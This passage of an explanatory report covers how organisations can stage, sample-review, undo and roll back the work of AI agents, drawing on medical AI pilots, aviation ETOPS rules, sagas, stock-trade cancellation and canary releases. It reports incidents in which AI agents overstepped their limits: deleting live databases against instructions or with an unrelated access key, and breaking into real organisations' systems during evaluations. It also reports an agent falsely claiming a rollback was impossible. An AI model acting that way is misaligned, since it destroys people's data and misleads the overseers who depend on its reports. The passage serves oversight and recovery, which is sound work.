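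Other critics worry more about what follows a successful pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted system without the scrutiny the original received. She also finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing system for medical AI with common standards.

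In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The agreement names the measures for judging each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but its review plan sets no passing scores. The plan also has no rule for moving the system back a stage, although the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time.

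Utah's terms for AI systems that start new treatments are more exact. Such a system can move on from prior approval only after it has agreed with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never missed a condition that should have made it stop. A severe adverse event returns every case to human review. In a pilot that prescribes acne creams, which began in October 2026, doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% a month (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026). A doctor chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

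### How far a twin-engine aircraft may fly from an airport

Aviation regulators expand permissions in stages too, and they set a failure rate for each stage. US rules normally require a twin-engine airliner to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport on one engine. Approval for extended operations, known as ETOPS, raises this to 120 minutes, 180 minutes or more. Approval depends on aircraft design, maintenance, crew training and how often the engines shut down in flight. The rates below are shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over the previous 12 months.

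| Flying time from an airport | Limit for the world fleet | Rate above which an airline must investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The world fleet's limit for 120-minute approvals drops to 0.02 once all operators have made the required modifications. A special 207-minute approval for the North Pacific is included in the 180-minute group.

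A rate of 0.02 is one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours. If one engine stops three hours from an airport, the chance that the other also stops on the way is about 3/50,000, or one in 17,000. For a flight of five and a half hours at a rate of 0.01, the chance is about one in 18,000. The stricter limit keeps the risk about the same even though the flight on one engine is nearly twice as long. This calculation holds only if the two failures are unrelated, so the rules also restrict mechanics from working on the same system on both engines during one maintenance visit.

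When the world fleet exceeds its limit, the manufacturers must issue instructions to operators for bringing the rate back down. An airline that exceeds its own limit must review its whole operation for common causes and systemic errors, and report its findings and any corrections to the Federal Aviation Administration within 30 days. It does not automatically lose its approval, which is sensible for small airlines because one shutdown in 20,000 engine-hours is already a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours and may be bad luck. The regulator can still restrict the airline if the investigation finds a real problem.

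An aircraft type that qualifies through experience normally needs 250,000 engine-hours, during which an engine that just met the 0.02 limit would have about five shutdowns. A manufacturer can instead run an extensive test programme, as Boeing did for the 777, which had 180-minute approval when it entered service in 1995. Relying on a track record suits engines better than agents, because a shutdown is hard to overlook and the airline counts every one, whereas the retailer has to look for its agent's errors.

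### Setting the rules for an agent

The retailer can run Dodge's plan separately in each stratum, requiring 100 clean reviews in a row before sampling starts. Using the error rates it guessed earlier, and assuming that reviewers miss nothing, it would need these numbers of reviews a week on average:

| Stratum | Actions a week | Sampling rate after 100 clean reviews | Reviews at the expected error rates | Reviews if error rates triple |
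|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 14,840 | 0.25% | 39 | 43 |
| Changes to orders and addresses | 4,000 | 2% | 130 | 339 |
| Refunds | 1,000 | 5% | 150 | 673 |
| Total | 19,840 | | 319 | 1,055 |

The expected workload fits within 340 reviews and leaves room for 15 planted errors. If error rates tripled, the staff would have three times as much work as they could do. The retailer can make refunds wait for approval or cap how many the agent may issue in a day, just as a factory can slow its line until inspectors catch up. If it lets refunds through unreviewed because staff are busy, it is no longer following the plan.

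Counting each stratum separately also prevents the agent from earning trust on easy work alone. If the retailer counted all reversible actions together, a run of 100 actions would include about 75 lookups and only five refunds. An agent that got one refund in five wrong would still get all five right about a third of the time. Utah's move to counting by medication group fixes the same weakness.

An agent can also build up a good record on easy cases by passing the difficult ones to people. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate covers only the renewals its system approved, and the system passed the difficult requests to doctors. Fierce Healthcare quotes the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz as saying it can "tune the system" to approve more of those requests. That could help patients waiting for a routine renewal, but the existing record contains few of these harder cases. An organisation that lets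 an agent ask for help less often should restart the count for the cases the agent now handles alone, as it should after any other update.

Rare severe errors need a different remedy. If the agent makes one severe error in every 10,000 actions, it has a 99% chance of getting through its first 100 without one. A longer qualifying run helps little unless it is thousands of actions long. At a 5% sampling rate, reviewers would examine a severe error after 200,000 actions on average, or about ten weeks, by which time the agent would have made 20. The retailer should keep requiring approval before irreversible and very costly actions, however good the record is. Dodge's plan responds only to errors that inspectors find, but the retailer should return the affected stratum to full review after any confirmed severe error, including one that a customer reports, just as an airline has to count every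 shutdown.

As trust grows, managers tend to give an agent harder work, for which its old record is a poor guide. A thousand correct refunds of $20 are little evidence that it will handle $500 refunds correctly. ETOPS requires a separate approval and a lower failure rate for longer flights. The retailer could similarly start each new tool, higher spending limit or new kind of customer under full review, and require a lower error rate where a mistake would cost more. It should also avoid extending the agent's powers and reducing review in the same month, since it would then have fewer reviews just when the work was least familiar. Doctronic hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once its system has proved safe. Under Utah's current rule, these could form a separate medication group and start with a doctor approving every renewal.

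Pressure to reduce review is harder to remove because some of it is reasonable. Reviews cost money and delay customers, and an agent that has done well may not need them. ISO 2859-1 limits the pressure by making tighter inspection automatic but requiring someone's agreement to reduce it. The retailer could write its criteria for reducing review before the agent starts, and give the decision to someone whose bonus does not depend on how many conversations the agent handles. Utah's acne pilot partly does this by letting the licensing board choose the doctor who oversees reviews.

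Reviewers have their own reason to overlook errors, because under Dodge's plan anyone who reports an error in a refund commits the team to at least 100 more reviews. The retailer could therefore require reviewers to have recently caught, say, 70% of planted errors before it allows any reduction in review. It also needs enough trained people to resume full review. If it moves its reviewers to other jobs after a good quarter and errors then increase, its only quick response may be to switch the agent off.

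## Undoing what an agent has done

If the retailer screens every reversible action and its reviewers recognise 70% of the errors the screen flags, they find about 23 of the agent's 40 harmful errors a week. Staff can cancel an action that is still on hold. If it has already taken effect, they have to undo it, as they do with errors they learn about only when a customer complains. How much they can undo depends on the kind of action and on what the retailer prepared before the agent acted.

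### Four kinds of action

Software can always cut an agent's memory back to an earlier point. *Revisable by Design*, a theoretical paper on agents, contrasts this with the agent's changes to the outside world, which software can reverse only in part. Those changes fall into four kinds:

| Kind of action | Example at the retailer | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can restore the earlier state exactly | A wrong entry in an order record | Snapshot or log |
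| Staff can only offset the effects | A refund that has reached a customer's card | Compensating step, such as a new charge |
| Software can hold the action back for a time | An email in the outbox | Delayed execution |
| Nobody can undo it | One customer's data sent to another | Prior approval |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A log that shows only that an address changed fails the first condition because it leaves out the old address.

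A snapshot is a copy of everything at one moment, so restoring it also undoes every change made since. A log of old and new values lets staff reverse one change and leave the rest alone. Either way, the software should save the old state before the agent acts and block the action if the save fails, as Waghmare and Sufi's test system did.

With delayed execution, the software accepts the agent's request but carries it out later unless somebody cancels it. Reviewers spend no time on actions that nobody questions, but the delay only helps if a person or another program checks the request before it ends. If a shop's office closes at weekends, a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday evening ends before anyone is back.

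Irreversible actions need approval beforehand. The retailer counts 160 of these a week. Strictly speaking, the count should also include every confirmation email, since a sent email can't be recalled, but its reviewers could not keep up with that many approvals. Holding ordinary emails for ten minutes is a reasonable compromise, because an automatic screen can check them in that time.

It can be hard to tell which kind an action belongs to. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use and judged that 333 of them change nothing. Of the other 203, they rated 115 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. AI helped draft these ratings. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 of the resulting ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Some differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change. Their software treats any tool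 it does not recognise as irreversible, a sensible default for the retailer too.

Making actions reversible may also reduce approval requests by less than a manager would hope. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded test runs of one model. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, and saving a copy before certain file edits would have removed just one of those requests. Few of the recorded actions were such edits, so a company whose agents mostly edit files might benefit more.

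### One mistaken request

Suppose a customer asks for her $8 delivery charge back because a parcel came late. The agent mistakes this for a request to return the $60 toaster in the parcel. It marks the toaster as returned, refunds $60 to her card, and emails her to say she doesn't need to send anything back. The retailer holds emails for ten minutes before sending them and sends refunds to the bank each evening.

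| Action | Undo after five minutes | Undo after three days | What remains after three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record edit | Restore the old status from the log | Restore the status and correct the stock count | The shop may have sold the "returned" toaster to someone else |
| Refund | Cancel it before the evening | Ask her to accept a charge of $52 | Two entries on her statement, or a loss if she refuses |
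| Email | Delete it from the outbox | Send a correction | She has read the first email and may have given the toaster away |

After five minutes, staff can undo everything and pay her the $8. After three days, they can restore the record, offset the refund and apologise for the email. They might do better to let her keep the money, though. If the correction takes an employee 20 minutes at $30 an hour, the retailer spends $10 trying to recover $52 from someone who did nothing wrong, and it may lose her as a customer.

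### Compensating steps in reverse order

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for undoing several connected steps in 1987. They called it a saga. A programmer divides a long job into small steps, *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on, and gives each one a compensating step, *C*₁, *C*₂, *C*₃. If *T*₃ fails without taking effect, the computer runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁

A rollback undoes the latest step first because later steps may rely on earlier ones. If a retailer's agent opens an account and then places an order in it, the retailer has to cancel the order before it closes the account. Messages are an exception. If the retailer has to replace a customer's charge for a toaster, it should send the customer a correction last, when it knows whether the new charge went through.

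An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a programmer cannot write out every undo sequence in advance. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that uses saved inputs, outputs and dependencies to work out which steps to undo. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that relies more on ordinary software. RAC logs every tool use and looks up the opposite tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". It asks a language model for the opposite tool only if neither the developer nor the tool's description specifies it. When a step fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and undoes the completed steps if neither works.

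Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, a plain agent, and a plain agent whose instructions explained how to recover from failures. In three new tasks, something went wrong that the task description had not mentioned. Each system tried each task three times, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail briefly | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
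| Schedule jobs on machines that fail for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book three flights, of which the third always fails, and cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is closest to the retailer's problem. Even with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four systems failed it all three times.

With only three attempts, a system that succeeds every time could still have a true success rate as low as 37%. Perera and colleagues also designed both the new tasks and RAC, and they had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run. In a larger set of simulated shop conversations, the plain agent succeeded in 90% of cases, SagaLLM in 98% and RAC in 100%. Passing the customer to a person without leaving side effects also counted as success. The evidence favours keeping a log and letting ordinary software manage the undo, but it does not show that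 the undo is reliable.

Undo systems can cause problems themselves. When Perera and colleagues removed the spending limit on the task with permanently broken machines, SagaLLM kept making new plans and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating steps before it stopped. RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it finds no opposite for it, so it could classify sending an email as harmless even though nobody can unsend it.

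A compensating step can also fail. If each of three steps independently works 95% of the time, about one undo in seven will not finish (1 − 0.95³ = 14%). RAC's published procedure stops at the first compensating step that fails and reports it, which leaves the earlier actions in place until a person deals with them. A timeout is harder to handle because the retailer may not know whether the bank made the new charge. If staff try again, they may charge the customer twice. Giving each charge a unique reference, which the bank accepts only once, prevents this.

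Most research on long-running agents barely addresses these problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 provided any way to roll back.

### Work that came after the error

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone else changes a file before the undo. They edited four small text files with a tool that agents use. In some tests, another edit followed, either in a separate paragraph or on the same line. They then tried three ways of undoing the first edit:

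| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| Separate paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the first edit |
| Same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

The results were the same for all four files. There were 48 tests in total, including a fourth scenario in which no saved copy was available and the system refused to make the edit. The tests covered small files and edits made one after another, so they are weak evidence about large systems where many people work at once. But they show that a file can match its original state exactly and still have lost somebody's work.

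Databases have the same problem. In another test, an agent's tool created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look just as it had before the tool ran, but it deleted the other person's row too. The researchers also tried a command that undoes the latest saved change in Git, which programmers use to track versions of code. A colleague had saved a change after the agent's, so the command removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

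The retailer can avoid much of this by checking the current value before restoring an old one. If the agent replaced a customer's address and the customer has since entered a third one, the software should keep that one and alert a person. Waghmare and Sufi's conditional database updates worked this way in their tests.

Sometimes the later work is correct in itself but relies on the error. If the retailer has sold the returned toaster to someone else, restoring the first customer's record doesn't help the second customer, so staff also have to find another toaster or cancel the second order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's steps may require coordinating with the others.

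### The Replit and PocketOS deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent then told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible.

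The rollback worked, Lemkin wrote in posts that LatestLY reproduces. Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback covered database changes, according to The Stack. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew, for *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, that saved checkpoints had made the recovery possible. Neon, which supplies databases for Replit's apps, keeps a history of all changes, typically for up to seven days, which probably explains why the agent's deletion was not final. If Lemkin had believed the agent for a week or so, he might have lost the data permanently.

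Replit then separated test databases from live ones and gave the agent access to its documentation. Replit now lets customers restore a live database to a point in the past seven or 28 days, depending on what they pay. Restoring the data does not restore the app's code, so the two may no longer be compatible.

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access key it found in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also allowed deletions. One command deleted the database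 in nine seconds, along with its backups, which the hosting company, Railway, kept in the same volume.

The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Restoring the backup also caused new errors. Customers who had joined in the previous three months were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

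Three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, Tom's Hardware reports. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable, and that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The recovered data probably came from those disaster backups, though he does not say so outright. By the time the data came back, PocketOS's customers had been working from the old copy for a weekend, so someone presumably had to combine the recovered records with the new bookings.

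Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used did not. Abdelwahab reports that Railway extended the delay to that interface within days of the incident. The company is also separating backups from volumes, according to Railway's *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*. These changes address the main fault, which was that one key could delete both the data and its backups.

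The retailer should keep at least one backup that the agent's access keys cannot delete. It should test this by deleting a practice database with the agent's keys and timing how long staff take to restore it. Lemkin and Crane both had reason at first to think their data was gone when it was not, and Crane's customers lost a weekend's normal work as a result.

### Why most bad trades stand

Stock exchanges have a formal procedure for undoing mistakes. They can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was far enough from a reference price, usually that of the last sale before it. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, which covers trades made away from the exchanges, sets these minimum differences for most shares:

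| Reference price | Outside normal hours | Normal hours, for shares not covered by price bands |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 20% | 10% |
| $25.01 to $50 | 10% | 5% |
| Above $50 | 6% | 3% |

If a share last sold for $40 and someone pays $43 before the market opens, the trade stands because the price is 7.5% above the last sale. If they pay $45, which is 12.5% above it, FINRA can cancel the trade. When a single event affects 20 or more securities within five minutes, the threshold for canceling trades is 30%.

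Time limits for undoing trades are short. A FINRA officer should generally act within 30 minutes of learning about the trade and, even in extraordinary circumstances, no later than the start of trading the next day. Nasdaq similarly proposed requiring members to request a review within 30 minutes of the trade (SEC, 2009).

During normal trading hours, stock exchanges now try to prevent bad prices instead of cancelling trades afterwards. Since 2013, price bands have stopped most shares from trading too far from recent prices. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) sets out Nasdaq's decision to let trades within the bands stand, with a few exceptions, such as when the reference price for the bands was wrong. Nasdaq argued that prevention could protect investors better than cancellation, and that investors wanted to know their trades would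 stand.

That certainty matters because the other party may already have relied on the trade. Someone who bought shares too cheaply may have sold them ten minutes later to a third person who did nothing wrong. The rule also depends on price. If a trader buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000 at the going rate, the mistake may be expensive, but the trade does not qualify as clearly erroneous.

The retailer's customers also need to know that a refund is final. The retailer could, for example, choose not to reclaim mistaken refunds that are more than 30 days old or smaller than $20, though it would still need to correct its own records and find the cause. It should correct mistakes that harmed a customer regardless of their age or size, because the customer did not choose to rely on them.

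### Deciding which past actions to reopen

Restoring an earlier version of the agent can stop new errors but, as *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) notes, it cannot undo what the agent has already done to users. The retailer also needs a look-back, in which staff review past actions to find others the fault affected.

After a serious finding in a patient's smear, a US rule requires the laboratory to re-examine all her negative smears from the previous five years that it still has, so the look-back is limited to one patient and a fixed period. A lesion can take years to develop, and someone may have missed an earlier sign of it. If the laboratory finds a discrepancy that would affect the patient's current care, it must tell her doctor and issue a corrected report. The retailer should likewise re-examine refunds it has already approved, since a reviewer who approved one bad refund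 may have approved others like it.

An agent's fault is more likely to recur wherever its cause is present than to be confined to one customer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a look-back by cause, in which the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered another company's systems. The review covered runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not anything in them had looked suspicious.

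Within a day of starting, Anthropic had found three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error meant that they did. In the most serious incident, the model obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

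Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 500 runs would have had only a 2% chance of including any of them, and Anthropic would have had to sample 39% of the runs to have a 95% chance. Random sampling is useful for discovering a fault, but once staff know what to look for, they should use software to search everything the fault could have affected.

Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the search of 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now say that there were no other incidents. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether the search was wide enough.

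Suppose a reviewer at the retailer discovers the mistaken toaster refund at midday on Thursday, and staff trace it to an instruction that someone changed on Monday morning. They could proceed as follows:

1. Stop the agent from issuing refunds, and establish the earliest moment the new instruction could have taken effect.
2. List every refund since then. At 1,000 a week, that is about 500.
3. Have software pick out the refunds that could share the fault, such as those where the customer mentioned delivery but received the price of a product. Include any that reviewers approved.
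4. Repair the ones whose undo is about to expire first, then the most costly.
5. Trace later actions that used the wrong records, such as sales of toasters that never came back.
6. Check a random sample from outside the selected group. If 300 refunds contain no error of this kind, the rate there is probably below 1%.

The last step would take most of a week's random reviews, so the retailer might use a smaller sample for a minor fault. Tracing later actions is much easier if the log connects each one to the records it relied on. *Always-On Agents* recommends recording these links for every effect outside the agent, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited list of things to repair.

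### How delay adds to the repairs

The number of errors to repair depends on how soon a reviewer sees one and how quickly the retailer then stops the agent. Let *s* be the sampling rate and *c* the catch rate. Each bad action has a chance of *sc* of being one that a reviewer selects and recognises, so the agent makes 1/(*sc*) bad actions on average, up to and including the one that reveals the fault. If it takes *r* actions a day, the fault spoils a share *p* of them, and *T* days pass between that action and the moment the agent stops, the average total is

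1/(*sc*) + *rpT*

Suppose a new fault causes an error in one refund in ten, or about 14 a day. The retailer samples 16% of refunds, and its reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see.

| Arrangement | Bad refunds up to the revealing one | Bad refunds before the agent stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review and stop within three days | 9 | 43 | 52 |
| Sample twice as many, still within three days | 4 | 43 | 47 |
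| Review and stop within half a day | 9 | 7 | 16 |

Reviewing the same number of refunds sooner helps far more than doubling the sample. A retailer that waits until the end of the week to review its sample loses much of this benefit.

When later actions build on an error, the number of repairs grows faster than the delay in noticing it. Suppose the agent enters ten wrong addresses a day, and later actions use each one once every five days on average. After *D* days there are 10*D* wrong addresses, and later actions have used them about *D*² times. If the retailer notices after a week, it has 70 addresses to correct and 49 later actions to examine. If it notices after four weeks, it has four times as many addresses to correct (280) and 16 times as many later actions to examine (784).

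After a long delay, the records needed for exact restoration may also be gone. If the retailer keeps seven days of database history and discovers a fault after ten, that history no longer contains the values the agent overwrote in the first three days. Staff would have to rebuild them from payments and emails, as Crane did.

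## Withdrawing a version and returning to an earlier one

Repairs cannot be completed while the faulty version is still running, because it keeps causing more errors. The retailer can stop the agent, but customers then have to wait for a person, so the retailer also needs an earlier version it can restore. The harm a faulty version does before it is withdrawn depends largely on how many customers the retailer released it to.

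### Releasing to a few customers first

Software companies often try a new version on a small share of their traffic, which engineers call a canary release after the birds that miners used to detect gas. For the retailer, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. Write down which results would end the release, and name the people who may end it.
2. Give the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of customers and keep the old version for the rest.
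3. Compare the two groups over the same days. If the new version stays within the limits, widen the release in steps.
4. If it crosses a limit, halt it.
5. Revert, so that the old version serves everyone.
6. Confirm that the old version is running everywhere and that the fault has gone.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its guide for engineers, gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If it serves 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate rises by one percentage point. The small share of traffic limits the harm, but the rise is easy to miss unless the company measures each version separately.

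Google advises against switching everyone at once and comparing the results before and after. If the retailer switched on a Monday, it would be comparing weekday customers with weekend ones. Running both versions side by side avoids this problem, but the versions still share the same records. If the new version marks toasters as returned when they are not, the old version will promise those toasters to other customers, and both groups will have more errors. The retailer should also compare each version with a fixed standard. It should assign each customer to one version, so that nobody changes versions mid-conversation.

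*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank releases its customer-service agents. For questions about card deliveries, the bank tried ten versions on real customers, starting each at 1% of traffic. Staff watched customer satisfaction, the error rate, and how often the agent passed a conversation to a person. The last measure helps show whether an agent scores well on satisfaction because it avoids hard cases.

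### Less harm but slower detection

A small release reduces the harm a fault does each day, but it also gives reviewers fewer chances to see the fault. Suppose again that a new version gets one refund in ten wrong, reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, and the retailer takes three days to review a refund and stop the agent.

| Arrangement | Bad refunds up to the revealing one | Time this takes | Bad refunds before the agent stops | Total |
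|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers, 16% of refunds reviewed | 9 | 15 hours | 43 | 52 |
| 5% of customers, 16% of refunds reviewed | 9 | 12 days | 2 | 11 |
| 5% of customers, every refund reviewed | 1.5 | 2 days | 2 | 3.5 |

In both of the first two arrangements, nine bad refunds happen before reviewers find one, because each bad refund has the same chance of review. The small release spreads those nine over a longer time. It mainly reduces the number of bad refunds after detection, while the retailer is still working out what to do. Since the new version handles only 50 refunds a week, staff can also review all of them, which makes detection much faster.

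Closer review doesn't help with errors that have not happened yet. An error that occurs once in 10,000 actions would happen about twice a week if the new version served every customer. At 5% of customers, it would happen about once every ten weeks, and a one-week trial would have a 9% chance of including it. The retailer will discover most rare faults after the full release, so it has to keep the old version ready long after the trial ends.

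Some faults are frequent but take time to appear. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the blogger paddo (2026) recounts how Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes, after its internal tests had found nothing wrong. Anthropic promised more gradual releases. Paddo objects that showing a change to 5% of users for six hours reveals nothing if complaints take three weeks to arrive. This supports longer trials, though a short one can still catch a version that fails immediately. Google's minimum trial length is the time it takes to finish one piece of work. For example, if a return takes two weeks from request to refund, a one-week trial can't show whether the agent handles returns correctly.

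### Setting the stopping limits

Repeatedly checking an ordinary statistical test can lead a manager to withdraw good versions as well as approve bad ones. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) found that developers at Netflix repeatedly ran a test designed to be used once. If such a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, running it at five evenly spaced points gives about a 14% chance of at least one. Lindon and colleagues replaced it with tests that keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often developers check the results.

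They also compare the whole range of results, because an average can hide a fault. A new version of Netflix's software might start films as quickly as before on average but make a few viewers wait much longer. The retailer's average refund could stay at $40 while a handful rose to $900.

Clinical trials face the same problem with higher stakes. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, often appoints a data monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians. The committee sees the results for each treatment while the trial is running, but the doctors treating the patients normally do not. The committee can recommend stopping the trial early, but the sponsor usually decides. Regulators can also halt a trial.

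Many committees use limits that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979. Suppose a trial will enrol 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and the committee looks at the deaths five times. At each look, it divides the difference between the two death rates by the standard error of that difference. The result, *z*, has to exceed these limits:

| Patients in each group | Limit for *z* |
|---|---|
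| 200 | 4.56 |
| 400 | 3.23 |
| 600 | 2.63 |
| 800 | 2.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.04 |

If 60 of the first 400 patients on the old drug have died (15%) and 36 of the 400 on the new one (9%), then

*z* = (0.15 − 0.09) ÷ √(0.12 × 0.88 × 2/400) = 2.61

where 0.12 is the death rate in both groups together. A single ordinary test would call this difference significant, since its limit is 1.96. The committee's limit at this look is 3.23, so the trial continues. If the death rates are the same at 600 patients a group, *z* is 3.20, which exceeds 2.63, and the committee has grounds to recommend stopping. The early limits are strict because a few deaths can still change the result. Over all five looks, the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

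Committees treat these limits as guidance and often accept weaker evidence when the new treatment seems to be harming people. The retailer has even more reason to stop early for harm, because withdrawing a good version by mistake does little damage: customers get the old version for a few more weeks. Under the Wald test described earlier, the retailer would reject the new version if reviewers found three errors in the first 230 reviews. At an error rate of 2%, reviewers who catch every error would find the third after 150 reviews on average, or a little over two working days. A single confirmed severe error should be enough to withdraw the version.

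Software can check other limits without a human reviewer. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists unusual patterns of tool use as a trigger for a rollback. If the new version issued refunds at twice the old version's rate, the retailer's software could halt it before anyone knew whether the refunds were wrong.

### How Knight Capital made its losses worse

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the regulator's findings. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

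Knight had written new code so that its customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that day. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work.

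Marked orders that reached the eighth server switched on Power Peg, a function that split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had traded the full amount. In 2005, however, Knight had moved the code that tracked how much had been traded and did not retest Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending orders, and 212 customer orders led to four million trades.

Knight had installed the code in stages, but this gave little protection because the orders that exposed the fault presumably arrived only when the exchange's programme opened. Staff missed other chances to catch the fault. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but employees did not generally read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit was not connected to the system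 that sent the orders and did not appear on the monitoring screen.

The technicians looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, and customers' orders still carried the marker meant for the new code, so the seven servers began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

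Disconnecting the system first would have stopped the losses from growing while the technicians investigated. The SEC found that Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The SEC also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

### Who may stop everything

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they use. They must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so that they can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the orders, though the firm does not need a single button for this.

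The regulation also requires someone chosen by senior management to approve each new algorithm and each substantial update. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. ESMA (2026) issued a briefing on areas where national supervisors had enforced the rules differently, including governance and testing.

Cancelling orders does not reverse trades that have already happened, and a faulty program may immediately send new orders. The regulation therefore also expects firms to be able to switch an algorithm off. The retailer likewise needs to be able to stop the agent and cancel the refunds and emails it has queued.

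*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that every trial release needs an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop. The retailer could let any reviewer on duty halt the agent and require a manager's approval to restart it. Some halts will be unnecessary, but waiting for a manager on a Saturday night could do far more harm.

### The order to restore older A320 software

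On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying as JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down without a command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed on, the aircraft briefly lost some altitude, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. EASA names this incident as the trigger for its order.

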